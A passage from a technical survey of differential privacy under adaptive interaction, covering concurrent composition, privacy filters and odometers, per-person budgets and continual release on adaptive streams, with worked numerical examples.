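3. Let the analyst talk to the k chosen systems in any order.

To check that this reproduces the real conversation, we can replace the mechanisms with their simulations one at a time, again treating the analyst and the other mechanisms as a single adversary. Since each simulation is exact against every adversary, a replacement does not change the distribution of the analyst's view. Each step in the earlier proof added to ε and δ because it changed the data.

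Only the first step uses b, and it finishes before the conversation starts. The rest is post-processing of k one-shot outputs, so every composition theorem for one-shot (ε, δ) releases also applies to alternating conversations. For two mechanisms with ε = ln 3 and δ = 0.01, the chance that at least one call reveals b is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. Together, the two mechanisms are (2 ln 3, 0.0199)-differentially private, whereas the earlier proof gives a δ of 0.04. For 100 mechanisms with ε = 0.1, the total ε of about 6.3 from advanced composition still holds if the analyst switches between them at will.

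The theorem also implies that k analysts, each with a separate (ε, δ) allowance, cannot exceed the composition bound by coordinating their questions and pooling their answers. *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) uses the theorem to analyse each interactive system separately and then combine the guarantees.

### Rényi and hypothesis-testing versions

Many privacy proofs use other measures that give tighter totals under composition. Rényi differential privacy bounds an average of powers of the probability ratio. For two distributions P and Q and an order α > 1, it bounds

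D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E[(P/Q)^(α−1)],

where the average is over outcomes drawn from P. Lyu proves that these bounds add up under concurrent composition, as they do when the mechanisms run one after another.

That proof tracks a remaining budget for each mechanism, defined as the largest divergence that any adversary could still produce by continuing to query that mechanism alone. An answer from one mechanism does not affect another's remaining budget, because the mechanisms use independent randomness. Lyu shows that, with a suitable form of averaging, the loss so far and the remaining budget together never exceed the original bound.

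Vadhan and Zhang (2022; conference version 2023) proved a more general result at about the same time in *Concurrent Composition Theorems for Differential Privacy*. They use f-differential privacy, which treats an attack as a statistical test of whether the dataset is x or x′. A false alarm means deciding x′ when the data are x, and a miss means deciding x when the data are x′. The function f gives the lowest miss rate the guarantee allows at each false-alarm rate. For ε = ln 3 and δ = 0.01, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate must miss at least 1 − 0.01 − 3 × 0.05 = 84% of the time.

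Vadhan and Zhang show that, for any f, a one-shot mechanism with the same guarantee can reproduce the whole conversation. They prove this by induction on the number of messages. If the analyst speaks first, each possible query leads to a shorter conversation, which one random draw can simulate. Separate draws for each query would together reveal too much, so the proof derives them all from one shared draw. If the mechanism speaks first, the proof combines the loss from its answer with the losses from the conversations that could follow. The function f can describe this combination exactly, but the pair (ε, δ) is too coarse to do so.

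The shared draw determines answers to questions that the analyst never asks. This does not weaken the guarantee, but the simulation is exact only for a single run. If an analyst could return a mechanism to an earlier state and ask a different question, the joint distribution of the two sets of answers might differ from the real mechanism's.

The first version of Vadhan and Zhang's paper also claimed a theorem for Rényi privacy. They withdrew the claim after Lyu found that the proof relied on a rule that holds only at order 1.

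### What the theorems assume

Lyu assumes finitely many possible queries and answers, and Vadhan and Zhang assume a limit on the total length of the conversation. Real software meets the first condition because computers store numbers with finite precision. The sparse vector mechanism's answers are already discrete, even though its noise is continuous in theory. The mechanism could run forever if every answer were "below", so a designer who relies on these proofs should also limit the number of queries.

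The theorems apply only if the systems use independent randomness. Suppose two systems add the same noise value to their answers. An analyst could ask each system one of Dwork and Roth's two sickle cell questions and subtract the answers, which would cancel the noise and reveal Mr X's status exactly, even though each system may be private by itself.

The theorems also assume that the dataset and every mechanism's privacy parameters are fixed in advance. Haney and colleagues extend the theorems to parameters that the adversary chooses during the interaction, and Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan extend them to changing data.

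### Checking programs with session types

A program can lose its privacy guarantee by misapplying a correct theorem, for example by querying a mechanism once too often. *Session Types for the Concurrent Composition of Interactive Differential Privacy* (Sannier, Baillot and Gaboardi, 2024) proposes an automatic check for such errors. A session type describes which messages two programs may exchange on a channel, and in what order. A type checker can compare the code with this description before the program runs.

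Sannier and colleagues write the analyst and the mechanisms as processes in a small formal language similar to the π-calculus, a standard model of programs that run at the same time and exchange messages. They express differential privacy as an approximate equivalence between the message sequences that the processes can produce on neighbouring data. Their main theorem is that every system that passes the type check is differentially private. A system that fails the check may still be differentially private.

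### Accuracy when queries depend on answers

A private mechanism can still give badly wrong answers to an adaptive analyst. Nikolov and Tang (2026) study this problem for linear queries in *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries*. A linear query assigns a number to each record and adds up the results. A count, for example, assigns 1 to records that qualify and 0 to the rest. An analyst looking for a group's median age might count the people under 50, then count those under 25 or under 75 depending on the answer. A large error at any step can lead the analyst to search the wrong age range from then on.

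Earlier in 2026, Nikolov, Tang and Ullman had published a mechanism that stores noisy values of certain sums and answers each query with a weighted combination of them. For queries fixed in advance, its error is close to that of the best such method given all the queries at the start. The mechanism stays private when the queries are adaptive, but its accuracy guarantee can fail, because an analyst can choose queries that line up with the stored noise.

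Suppose an answer combines 10,000 stored noise values, each with a standard deviation of 1, using weights of +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs of the weights are independent of the noise, most of the errors cancel and their total has a standard deviation of 1. If every weight has the same sign as its noise value, none of them cancel and the total is about 80. An analyst who already knows much of the data could work out the noise from earlier answers and look for queries whose weights match its signs.

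The new mechanism keeps a public estimate of the data and answers queries from it. For each query, it uses fresh noise to test whether the estimate is accurate enough for that kind of question. If not, it publishes a new noisy measurement and corrects the estimate to match. It then moves the corrected part into a separate layer so that later corrections in the original layer cannot change it. Eight layers are enough for a million queries. As in the sparse vector technique, the privacy loss depends mainly on the number of corrections, not the number of queries. The accuracy guarantee holds whatever the analyst asks, as long as none of the fresh noise values is unusually large.

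Nikolov and Tang prove that the error is at most γ₂(Q) times a power of log N, where N is the number of possible records and γ₂(Q) measures the error of the best method that builds its answers from noisy sums and has all the queries Q in advance. They also prove that any private mechanism that answers queries as they arrive must sometimes have error larger by a factor of about √(log N)/log log N, even if the analyst fixes the queries beforehand.

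For large datasets, adaptive questions therefore increase the best achievable error by at most a power of log N. This answers a question that Bun, Steinke and Ullman left open in 2017, after finding an exponential gap between fixed and adaptive queries for a specially designed class of non-linear queries. Nikolov and Tang had expected a large gap for linear queries too, and were using the AI model GPT6-Astra to help prove it when the model proposed an algorithm that disproved their conjecture. The model also suggested the layers and the method of correcting the estimate.

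The result is also useful outside privacy. Analysts who explore a dataset adaptively can mistake its quirks for facts about the wider population, and accurate, differentially private answers are known to limit this mistake. For m yes-or-no queries on a sample of n people, the new mechanism estimates population shares with an error of about √(γ₂(Q)/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous bound was about m^(1/4)/√n. Since γ₂(Q) is at most √m, the new bound is never worse apart from those factors, and it is much better when γ₂(Q) is small.

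## Setting privacy budgets and dropping people as results arrive

An analyst rarely knows at the start how much privacy budget to give each question. Rough counts may be enough for a first look at hospital data, while a surprising result needs a more accurate follow-up. Fully adaptive composition lets the analyst choose the number of questions and their privacy parameters as results arrive, which the composition theorems covered so far do not allow.

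*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which only the stopping time is adaptive. This is a special case of choosing the privacy parameters adaptively, because stopping is equivalent to setting ε = 0 in every later round. An analyst asks counting queries, each with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, until a noisy answer exceeds some threshold. The loop could run for any number of rounds, so no useful fixed overall ε covers the whole program. If the loop ends after 50 rounds, the analyst would like to claim the guarantee for 50 rounds.

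### Why advanced composition fails after the fact

That claim is correct for basic composition, because under pure privacy the total loss cannot exceed the sum of the parameters actually used. Rogers and colleagues prove this and extend it to δ > 0, as long as the δ values sum to at most a limit set at the start.

Advanced composition limits the probability that the privacy loss exceeds its bound only if the parameters, including the number of rounds, are fixed in advance. An adversary that knows both neighbouring datasets can compute the loss after every answer and stop when it is unusually high. The number of rounds then depends on the answers, and the loss is more likely to exceed the bound for that number than for one fixed in advance.

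Suppose the bound fails with probability 1% at any given round. At checkpoints after 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 answers, the running loss comes almost entirely from answers given since the previous checkpoint, so the bound has a nearly independent 1% chance of failing at each one. With enough such checkpoints, an adversary will almost certainly find one where the bound fails.

Rogers and colleagues use this argument to prove that a bound holding at every round must sometimes be larger than advanced composition's. For a dataset of n records, it must grow at least in proportion to √(Σεᵢ² · log(log(n)/δ)), where advanced composition has log(1/δ) instead of log(log(n)/δ). The difference is usually small. With a million records and δ = 10⁻⁶, the square root is about 9% larger.

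### Filters and odometers

Rogers and colleagues define two tools for privacy parameters that are chosen adaptively. A privacy filter starts with a fixed total budget (ε, δ). Before each query runs, the filter checks the parameters of that query and all earlier ones, then either continues or halts. It is valid if the whole interaction is (ε, δ)-differentially private against every adversary. A privacy odometer outputs an upper bound on the privacy loss so far after every round, without a preset budget. All of these bounds must hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

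A filter can avoid the extra factor because its guarantee concerns a single total chosen beforehand. Rogers and colleagues built one that matches advanced composition up to constants. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, matched the constants too. Their filter halts if running the next query would make either of these true:

√(2 ln(1/δ′) · Σεₘ²) + ½ Σεₘ² > ε

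Σδₘ > δ″

The sums include the next query, and the whole interaction is (ε, δ′ + δ″)-differentially private.

Take a budget of ε = 1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, and suppose every query is purely private. The rule then allows Σεₘ² to reach about 0.0349. The analyst begins with 100 rough counts, looks more closely at one district, and then wants one accurate figure:

| Request | Σεₘ² if allowed | Left side of the first condition | Decision |
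|---|---|---|---|
| 100 counts at ε = 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.53 | Continue |
| 40 counts at ε = 0.02 | 0.0260 | 0.86 | Continue |
| 1 count at ε = 0.1 | 0.0360 | 1.02 | Halt |
| 1 count at ε = 0.09 instead | 0.0341 | 0.99 | Continue |

The last row assumes that the analyst may revise a rejected request, which does not affect the guarantee.

If every count has ε = 0.01, basic composition allows 100 counts, Rogers and colleagues' filter about 150, and the newer filter 349. The advanced composition formula given earlier allows 337 counts with all parameters fixed in advance. The newer filter allows slightly more because its second term is smaller. Choosing parameters along the way therefore doesn't reduce the number of counts below what advanced composition allows.

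The proof tracks a quantity that cannot increase on average. For an order α > 1, let

Wₙ = exp((α − 1) · Σₘ≤ₙ (lossₘ − ½αεₘ²)).

For a mechanism with pure εₘ-differential privacy, the average of exp((α − 1) · lossₘ) is at most exp((α − 1) · ½αεₘ²), whatever the earlier outputs were. Each round therefore multiplies W by a factor that averages at most 1. Since W starts at 1, its average stays at or below 1 however the analyst chooses the parameters or the stopping time. The filter caps Σεₘ² on every possible path, so this bound on W's average implies a Rényi bound on the whole interaction, which a standard conversion turns into an (ε, δ) guarantee.

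*Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) introduced a filter based on this argument. It adds up the queries' Rényi parameters ρₜ at one order α and halts before the sum exceeds a budget B. Whitehouse and colleagues extended the argument to δₘ > 0 by treating each mechanism as one that fails with probability δₘ and otherwise obeys a Rényi bound. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) notes that an analyst generally has to fix the order before a Rényi filter starts, and so cannot switch later to whichever order gives the best result.

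Whitehouse and colleagues also construct three types of odometer. One, tuned for the budget in the example, gives a loss of about 1.08 when Σεₘ² reaches 0.0349, compared with 1.00 from the filter's formula. At a tenth of that sum, it gives 0.37 instead of 0.31. No odometer is tightest at every point, because a bound that is tighter early on has to be looser later.

### Exact accounting can exceed the budget

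Numerical methods can calculate the total loss almost exactly when the parameters are fixed in advance. When the parameters depend on earlier results, a filter is not valid in general if it applies these methods to the queries chosen so far and halts when the exact total reaches the budget. Two papers from February 2026, *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues) and *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues), prove this independently.

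A small example shows the problem, with a deliberately large δ to keep the arithmetic simple. Let the budget be ε = ln 3 and δ = 0.375. The first query is randomized response with ε = ln 3. The analyst then chooses between two mechanisms:

- A is another randomized response with ε = ln 3.
- B reveals the dataset with probability 0.375 and otherwise outputs nothing.

The exact δ at ε = ln 3 is 9/16 − 3 × 1/16 = 0.375 if the analyst always chooses A, and it is also 0.375 if the analyst always chooses B, so the filter accepts either choice. Suppose instead that the analyst chooses A when the first answer points to dataset x, and B when it points to x′. When the data are x, the first answer points to x′ a quarter of the time, and B then reveals the dataset with probability 0.375. The true δ is 0.375 + 1/4 × 0.375, or about 0.47.

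After an answer that points to x, a little more evidence can push the probability ratio past e^ε, so A does more damage. After an answer that points the other way, only a complete leak can push the ratio that far, so B does more damage. The filter checks each sequence of queries as if the analyst had planned it from the start, so it doesn't account for an analyst who chooses whichever mechanism is worse after each answer.

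Regehr and colleagues show that exact accounting is valid for every budget only if all combinations of queries can be ranked from most to least private. Queries that add Gaussian noise to results from the full dataset can be ranked, but queries that satisfy pure differential privacy cannot always be. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter also fails for queries that add Gaussian noise to results from a random sample, a standard step in private machine learning.

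Regehr and colleagues prove that the damage is limited. For k queries for which two neighbouring datasets are equally hard to tell apart in either direction, the parameters grow by at most a factor proportional to log k. They also give a valid alternative, the residue filter, which updates the remaining budget after every query so that the query and the new remainder together never exceed the old budget. When there are many queries and each satisfies pure differential privacy with a small parameter, a Gaussian version allows about π/2 times as many as the previous Gaussian filter, and asymptotically as many as if the analyst had fixed them all in advance.

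### Launching interactive mechanisms along the way

An analyst may also want to start a sparse vector mechanism partway through an analysis and alternate between it and other queries. Haney and colleagues prove that every valid filter or odometer for one-shot mechanisms remains valid in this setting, for both (ε, δ) and f-differential privacy. For Rényi privacy at a fixed order, they prove that adding up the parameters remains valid. The exact-accounting filter is still invalid here because it is invalid even for one-shot queries.

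The filter deducts a mechanism's total ε from the privacy budget when the mechanism launches. A sparse vector mechanism with a total ε of 0.3 counts as one query with ε = 0.3, however many questions the analyst then asks it.

For (ε, δ) and f-differential privacy, the proof uses the earlier result that a single random draw can simulate an interactive mechanism. Each draw happens when its mechanism is launched, so the filter handles it as an ordinary one-shot query. A person-in-the-middle component then uses the draws to simulate all the interactions.

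No such simulation exists for Rényi privacy, so Haney and colleagues use induction. Once the first mechanism has used ε₁ of a budget ε, the proof represents everything launched later by one placeholder mechanism with the remaining ε − ε₁. Lyu's theorem for concurrent composition applies to the first mechanism and the placeholder, and the proof then repeats the step for the mechanisms inside the placeholder.

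Haney and colleagues define odometers differently from Rogers and colleagues. They fix a threshold (ε, δ) in advance and cut off the adversary's view just before the odometer's reading reaches it. The odometer is valid if the shortened view is (ε, δ)-differentially private for every choice of threshold. Before these results, software libraries that allowed adaptive parameters had to make analysts finish with one interactive mechanism before starting the next.

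### A separate budget for each person

All the filters so far count every query's privacy loss against everyone, although many queries barely involve most people. For example, a count of asthma patients reveals nothing about someone who is not in the count. Feldman and Zrnic's individual filter keeps a separate running total of privacy loss for each person.

Suppose a query assigns the value q(X) to a person with data X, adds up the values and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. That person's Rényi loss at order α is

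ρ = α · q(X)² / (2σ²).

For a count, q(X) is 1 for people in the group and 0 for everyone else. Before each query, the filter computes every person's loss and adds it to their running total. It excludes from the query anyone whose total would exceed the budget B, and the rest form the active set. The whole interaction satisfies Rényi differential privacy with parameter B, however many queries the analyst asks.

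With σ of about 17, ten counts together are (1, 10⁻⁶)-differentially private. A filter that deducts every count from every patient's budget would stop the analyst after ten counts. The individual filter could allow a thousand counts of different conditions, as long as it includes each patient in no more than ten.

The active set depends on earlier outputs, because those outputs influence which queries the analyst asks, but this does not break the proof. Suppose two runs, one with Ana's data and one without, have produced the same outputs so far. The analyst has then asked the same queries in both. Ben's running loss depends only on those queries and his own data, so he is active in both runs or in neither. The same is true of everyone except Ana, so the two active sets can differ only in whether they include Ana.

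If Ana is active, the next answer increases her privacy loss by at most the amount the filter has recorded for her. If the filter has dropped her, the two active sets are identical and the next answer adds nothing to her loss. Her total never exceeds B, and the Rényi filter theorem applies even though the individual losses depend on earlier outputs. The same argument works for each person.

For this reason, a person's loss must not depend on anyone else's data. Feldman and Zrnic define it as the worst case over all datasets that contain that person. If Ben's loss instead depended on how unusual he is in the actual dataset, removing Ana could change his loss and the point at which the filter drops him. Later answers could then reveal information about Ana even after the filter had dropped her.

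### Why the running losses stay secret

An ordinary filter can safely reveal that it has halted, because its decision depends only on parameters that the analyst chose. But individual losses depend on the data, so if Ana's running loss rises after a count of HIV patients, anyone who can see that loss learns that she was in the count.

The individual filter therefore cannot reveal whom it has dropped or refuse a query because someone's budget has run out. *Big Bird* (2025) describes how web browser systems with individual budgets silently leave out anyone who has exhausted theirs and return a noisy answer as usual. The system can safely show Ana her own running loss, since that loss depends only on her data and on outputs that are already private. Her device could keep the record and stop responding when her budget runs out.

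### What dropping people does to accuracy

Feldman and Zrnic's accuracy guarantee covers only the active set. Suppose 1,000 patients have diabetes, but 200 of them have been dropped after appearing in ten counts. The next diabetes count will be around 800, with the usual noise of about 17, and the analyst can't tell from the answer that people are missing. Patients with many conditions run out of budget first, so the patients who remain are increasingly the healthier ones.

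The same thing happens when a language model answers questions by looking up private documents. *From One Query to Many* (2026) describes MURAG, a system that gives each document a budget and deducts from it whenever the document's relevance to a question passes a threshold. The most frequently used documents are dropped first. A loose threshold wastes budget because the system also deducts from documents that pass the threshold but are left out of the final selection.

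An analyst can check for this problem by asking for a noisy count of active people. Each person drops out only once, so repeated counts can add fairly little privacy loss. If the analyst only needs to know whether enough people remain, the sparse vector technique adds even less.

Feldman and Zrnic tested individual accounting by training a neural network to recognize handwritten digits. At each step, private training limits the size of every example's gradient to a clipping value C and adds noise. Standard accounting charges every example as if its gradient had size C, but examples that the model already classifies well usually have much smaller gradients. The new method continues training after the standard method would stop, using whatever budget each example has left. These are the average test accuracies over ten runs, with δ = 10⁻⁵:

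| ε | Tuned settings, standard | Tuned settings, individual | Clipping value too high, standard | Clipping value too high, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93.29% | 93.64% | 84.47% | 92.25% |
| 0.5 | 94.62% | 94.90% | 92.07% | 94.30% |
| 1.0 | 96.25% | 96.25% | 94.45% | 95.33% |

With tuned settings, the gains from the extra steps are smaller than the variation between runs. At the tuned clipping value, the hard examples had already used up their budgets, so the model had little left to learn from in the extra steps. The extra steps helped much more when the clipping value was too high, because many useful examples still had budget left.

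Training for too long can also reduce accuracy, since the noise stays the same while fewer examples contribute. In the runs that continued past the standard stopping point, Feldman and Zrnic chose the final model by checking training accuracy every five steps. A full privacy guarantee would require adding noise to these checks. They did not add it, but estimated that doing so would use less than 1% of the privacy budget. They expect individual accounting to help most where tuning is impractical, such as when human analysts choose the queries or the data stay on users' devices.

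## Publishing statistics on a stream that reacts to them

A health agency might publish a running count of infections and update it with every new report. People who see the count rise may avoid crowds or get tested, so the published numbers affect which records arrive next. Researchers call this setting continual release. One person's record counts towards every total published after it arrives, and later records may depend on the noise in earlier totals.

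### The binary-tree counter

Suppose each record is 1 for an infection and 0 otherwise, and a mechanism publishes the running total after each of T = 2²⁰ (about a million) records. Neighbouring streams have the same length and differ in one record, so their totals differ by at most 1 at every step.

Two simple methods work badly at ε = 1. One adds fresh Laplace noise to every total. The first record affects about a million totals, so basic composition requires noise with a scale of about a million on each. The other adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to every record and sums the noisy records. This is private, but by the end of the stream the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 1,450.

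The binary-tree mechanism, introduced by two research groups around 2010, does much better. It treats the records as the leaves of a binary tree. Each node holds the sum of the records below it, plus noise that the mechanism draws once, when the last of those records arrives. The total after seven records is the sum of three nodes, which cover records 1 to 4, records 5 and 6, and record 7.

Each record counts toward 21 nodes, one at each level of the tree, so adding noise of scale 21 to every node gives ε = 1 overall. Each total uses at most 20 nodes, so its noise has a standard deviation of at most about 133. According to Jain and colleagues, the largest error over the whole stream grows at most in proportion to log² T, and every private counter has an error of at least order log T.

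The tree is accurate because it reuses noise. For example, the totals after five and six records both include the same noise, which was added to the sum of records 1 to 4. So a composition theorem that requires fresh noise for each published total doesn't apply directly to the totals.

### The challenge game

Jain and colleagues define privacy for such streams using the single-event version of the hidden-bit game described earlier. The adversary chooses one round as the challenge round and sends two records in it, such as Ana's record and a dummy record of zeros. The hidden bit determines which of them reaches the mechanism. In every other round, the adversary sends a single record, which may depend on all earlier outputs.

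To prove that the tree is private in this game, Jain and colleagues build a simulator without access to the switch. In a stream of eight records with the challenge in round 3, the challenge record is included in four nodes, which cover record 3, records 3 and 4, records 1 to 4, and all eight records. A small separate mechanism reads the switch and gives the simulator four noisy copies of the challenge record, each with privacy parameter ε/4.

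The simulator can compute every other node by itself, because it receives all the other records. For the node that covers records 1 to 4, it takes one noisy copy and adds records 1, 2 and 4. Record 4 may depend on the total published in round 3, but the simulator has record 4 by the time it completes the node. The adversary's view is exactly the same as in the real game, and it is computed from only the four noisy copies and data that the adversary supplied. Basic composition and post-processing then give ε for the whole stream. The same argument works with Gaussian noise.

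### When a proof for fixed streams carries over

The simulator was designed for the tree, so a new mechanism would need its own simulator. It would be easier to prove privacy for fixed streams and then apply a general rule that extends the proof to adaptive streams.

For pure privacy, the theorem of Denisov and colleagues is such a rule, and it covers the tree with Laplace noise. With δ > 0 there can be no rule for all mechanisms, as the example of the published secret number showed. Chan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy*, give conditions under which an approximate guarantee for fixed streams holds on adaptive streams with the same ε and δ:

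1. **Fresh randomness:** the output in each round depends only on the records so far and on a random value drawn for that round, independently of all other rounds.
2. **Stable privacy cost:** if two streams differ in one record, the records they have in common do not change how much each round's output reveals about the difference.

The fixed-stream guarantee has to hold for every stream length. The mechanism may also publish anything it computes from these outputs, since that is post-processing.

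The tree's published totals fail the first condition because they share noise. Chan and colleagues therefore apply the conditions to the noisy node values, which each have their own noise, and treat the totals as post-processing. The node values also meet the second condition. If the two streams differ by 1 in record 3, the sums of records 1 to 4 also differ by 1, because record 4 adds the same amount to both. The noise therefore hides the difference equally well whatever record 4 is.

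An earlier version of the theorem, from before the paper's conference publication, required only fresh randomness. Chan and colleagues have since added the second condition, and they give a two-round mechanism that shows why it is needed. The first input b and the second input q are each 0 or 1. The mechanism draws its outputs independently, with these probabilities:

| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
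| First output is 1 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Second output is 1, if q = 0 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Second output is 1, if q = 1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

When ε = 0, δ is the largest difference that any event can have between its probabilities on two neighbouring streams. For fixed streams, the largest difference is 0.09. An adaptive adversary that wants to find out b can choose q after seeing the first output. The next table divides the difference between b = 0 and b = 1 according to the first output:

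| First output | Contribution if q = 0 | Contribution if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0231 | 0.0040 |
| 1 | 0.0669 | 0.0760 |
| Total for a fixed q | 0.0900 | 0.0800 |

The adversary copies the first output into q. Its distinguishing advantage is then 0.0231 from the case where the first output is 0 and 0.0760 from the case where it is 1, for a total of 0.0991. The mechanism is therefore not (0, 0.09)-differentially private on adaptive streams, even though both rounds use fresh randomness. The second input is the same in both versions of the game, but it changes how much the second output reveals about b, which violates the stable-cost condition.

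The proof is by induction on the number of rounds. If the streams differ in the first round, all later records are common to both. The adversary's choices then can't change the distribution of the privacy loss in any later round, by the second condition, and the rounds contribute independently, by the first. The total privacy loss therefore has the same distribution as for some fixed stream. If the first records are equal, the first output reveals nothing about the switch, and the rest of the stream is a shorter game of the same kind.

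The theorem also covers a broader family of mechanisms that publish fixed combinations of noisy sums, including mechanisms that use Gaussian noise. A mechanism that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions may still be private on adaptive streams, but it needs its own proof.

### A task that adaptive streams make impossible

These rules cover only privacy. A mechanism that remains private on adaptive streams may still become less accurate, because the adversary can choose records that make the statistics harder to publish accurately.

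Jain and colleagues had shown that continual release can itself increase the error. Suppose each record lists which of d medical conditions a person has, and the agency publishes the name of the most common one. Publishing it once requires an error of about (log d)/ε cases, while publishing it continually can require an error that grows as T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

A simple mechanism achieves this rate by recomputing its answer at regular intervals and repeating it in between. With m recomputations, the answer can be out of date by T/m records, and composition makes the noise grow in proportion to √m/ε. These two errors are about equal when m is (εT)^(2/3). For a million records and ε = 1, the mechanism recomputes every 100 records, with an error of around 100 cases, ignoring constants and logarithms.

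The mechanisms in that paper work on adaptive streams, and the matching lower bounds hold even for fixed streams, so adaptivity made no real difference for these tasks. Jain and colleagues left open whether it matters for any task, and Bun and colleagues answered yes in April 2026.

The task begins with d people who each contribute a secret bit, +1 or −1, while the mechanism publishes nothing. These bits form a list b. New participants then arrive one at a time, each contributing a list of d values of +1 or −1. After each arrival, the mechanism must publish a list y of length d.

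The accuracy requirement uses the correlation between two lists, meaning the share of positions where they agree minus the share where they disagree. For a parameter α below 1/2, y must satisfy two conditions:

- its correlation with b is α;
- its correlation with each list v that has arrived is α times the correlation between b and v.

The permitted deviation is α²/100 in each case. At α = 0.1, y must agree with b in 55% of positions. It must also be almost unrelated to every list that has arrived, except for any similarity that b explains.

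On fixed streams, one round of randomized response solves the task. The mechanism keeps each secret bit with probability (1 + α)/2 and flips it otherwise, stores the resulting list, and publishes it after every arrival. At α = 0.1, this gives ε of about 0.2 and δ = 0. The incoming lists don't depend on which bits the mechanism flips, so they are very unlikely to correlate strongly with the flips.

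The number of arrivals for which this mechanism stays accurate grows exponentially with α⁴d. Because the tolerance is strict, a concrete example needs enormous numbers. With α = 0.1 and 10 billion people in the setup phase, the standard bound on such random sums guarantees accuracy for about 50 billion arrivals. Doubling the setup phase to 20 billion people roughly squares the guaranteed number of arrivals.

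An adaptive adversary can make the stored list y wrong with one extra arrival, by reading y and sending it back as the next participant's list. The new arrival then has a correlation of 1 with y, but the task allows a correlation of only about α², or 0.01. The mechanism must publish a different list to remain accurate.

The adversary keeps sending each output back as the next input. An accurate mechanism then has to produce lists that each have a correlation of 0.1 with b but only about 0.01 with one another. These lists behave like separate noisy copies of b, so a majority vote in each position removes most of the noise. Bun and colleagues prove that about 100/α² outputs are enough. At α = 0.1, the vote uses around 10,000 outputs and recovers more than 94% of the secret bits.

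To turn this into a violation of differential privacy, the adversary picks b at random and uses one random person's bit as the challenge. The mechanism's input doesn't distinguish this person from the others, so the majority vote is as likely to be right about the challenge bit as about any other. Under differential privacy with ε = 1/5 and δ = 1/20, the adversary could guess that bit correctly at most 57% of the time. So no mechanism with this guarantee on adaptive streams can stay accurate with 99% probability for more than O(1/α²) steps, however large d is.

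The adversary makes the stored-list mechanism inaccurate but no less private. The mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy, so its ε is the same on adaptive streams, by the theorem of Denisov and colleagues. Repeating a list the adversary already has reveals nothing new. The theorem of Bun and colleagues rules out mechanisms that are both private and accurate on adaptive streams.

Bun and colleagues adapted the task from the 2017 work by Bun, Steinke and Ullman on adaptive queries. In that work the data stay fixed and each query can add many forbidden lists, while in the streaming version each arrival adds only one and the question never changes. They built the task to separate fixed streams from adaptive ones, and they ask whether a more natural task would also separate them. They also ask whether there is a task for which every accurate mechanism that is private on fixed streams reveals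 its data outright on adaptive ones. Such a task would have to require δ > 0, because pure privacy on fixed streams always implies pure privacy on adaptive ones.

### Naming the least busy clinic

In *Differentially Private Continual Release with Relative Error*, Li, Wang and Ye (2026) found a gap for a more familiar kind of task. Suppose a website continually reports which of d clinics has had the fewest visits so far. Patients who read it may then go to that clinic.

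Li and colleagues allow a relative error as well as an additive one. If the quietest clinic has had m visits, the website may name any clinic with at most (1 + γ)m + α visits, where γ is a chosen fraction such as 0.1 and α is a number of visits. For large totals, a 10% error may be harmless even if it amounts to thousands of visits.

The mechanism keeps its current answer and uses a version of the sparse vector technique to test whether that answer is still good enough. If the test fails, the mechanism chooses a new answer at random, strongly favouring clinics with few visits. Its privacy loss depends mainly on how often it chooses a new one.

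For the related task of naming the busiest clinic, the published answer needs to change only a limited number of times, because it becomes inaccurate only after the highest total has grown by a factor of about 1 + γ. With γ = 0.1, a total can grow by that factor only about 145 times before it reaches a million. This limit applies to adaptive streams too.

The argument fails for the quietest clinic, because the named clinic may become busy while another still has no visits. On a fixed stream, however, the visits can't depend on the mechanism's random choices. Most choices fail only if visits are added to most of the quiet clinics, which soon raises the lowest total, so the number of changes stays small. For approximate privacy, Li and colleagues obtain an additive error of about 1/(ε√γ), ignoring logarithmic factors.

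On an adaptive stream, patients can go to whichever clinic the website names. Each named clinic becomes busy while the others stay at zero, so the mechanism may have to change its answer about as many times as there are clinics. Li and colleagues prove that allowing a relative error does not help in this case. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the additive error can still be as large as the smallest of √d/ε, T^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) and T, and a mechanism can achieve this bound without any relative error.

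The proof again shows that an accurate mechanism would reveal too much. In it, n people answer d/2 yes-or-no questions, and they all agree on almost every question. The adversary represents each question by two clinics, and each person visits the first for a yes or the second for a no. If everyone agrees on a question, one of its clinics has no visits, and identifying the empty clinic reveals the shared answer.

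Whenever the mechanism names a clinic, the adversary sends n more visits there. If the permitted error is below n, the mechanism must name a different clinic next time and keep avoiding the clinics that everyone visited. After enough rounds, its outputs reveal the answers to most of the questions. Earlier work had shown that a private algorithm can recover this much only if n is at least about √d/(ε log d), so the permitted error must be at least that large.

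Li and colleagues find no such gap for naming the busiest clinic or for estimating the highest or lowest total. Their accurate mechanisms work only if no record has a negative value. If visits could be subtracted as well as added, allowing relative error would not improve the bounds.

### Hiding whether someone took part

The challenge game replaces Ana's record with a dummy, and everyone else keeps their place in the stream. This is a reasonable model if the agency publishes once a day and a day without a visit counts as a zero. If the agency publishes after every arrival, removing Ana leaves no gap, so everyone after her moves up one place.

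For example, deleting the first record from the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … gives 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which differs from the original at every position. The earlier privacy proof for the tree relied on the fact that changing one record affects only 21 nodes. A deletion can change almost all of the roughly two million nodes, so that proof no longer gives a useful bound.

Grouping the records into batches of 100 does not fix this. If Ana is in the first batch, removing her moves someone from the second batch into the first, someone from the third into the second, and so on.

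Chan and colleagues solve this problem with randomized buffering. Arrivals wait in a queue, and the mechanism releases them in order, in batches of random size. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carl, Dev and Eve arrive in that order:

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| With Ana | Ana, Ben | Carl, Dev, Eve |
| Without Ana | Ben, Carl | Dev, Eve |

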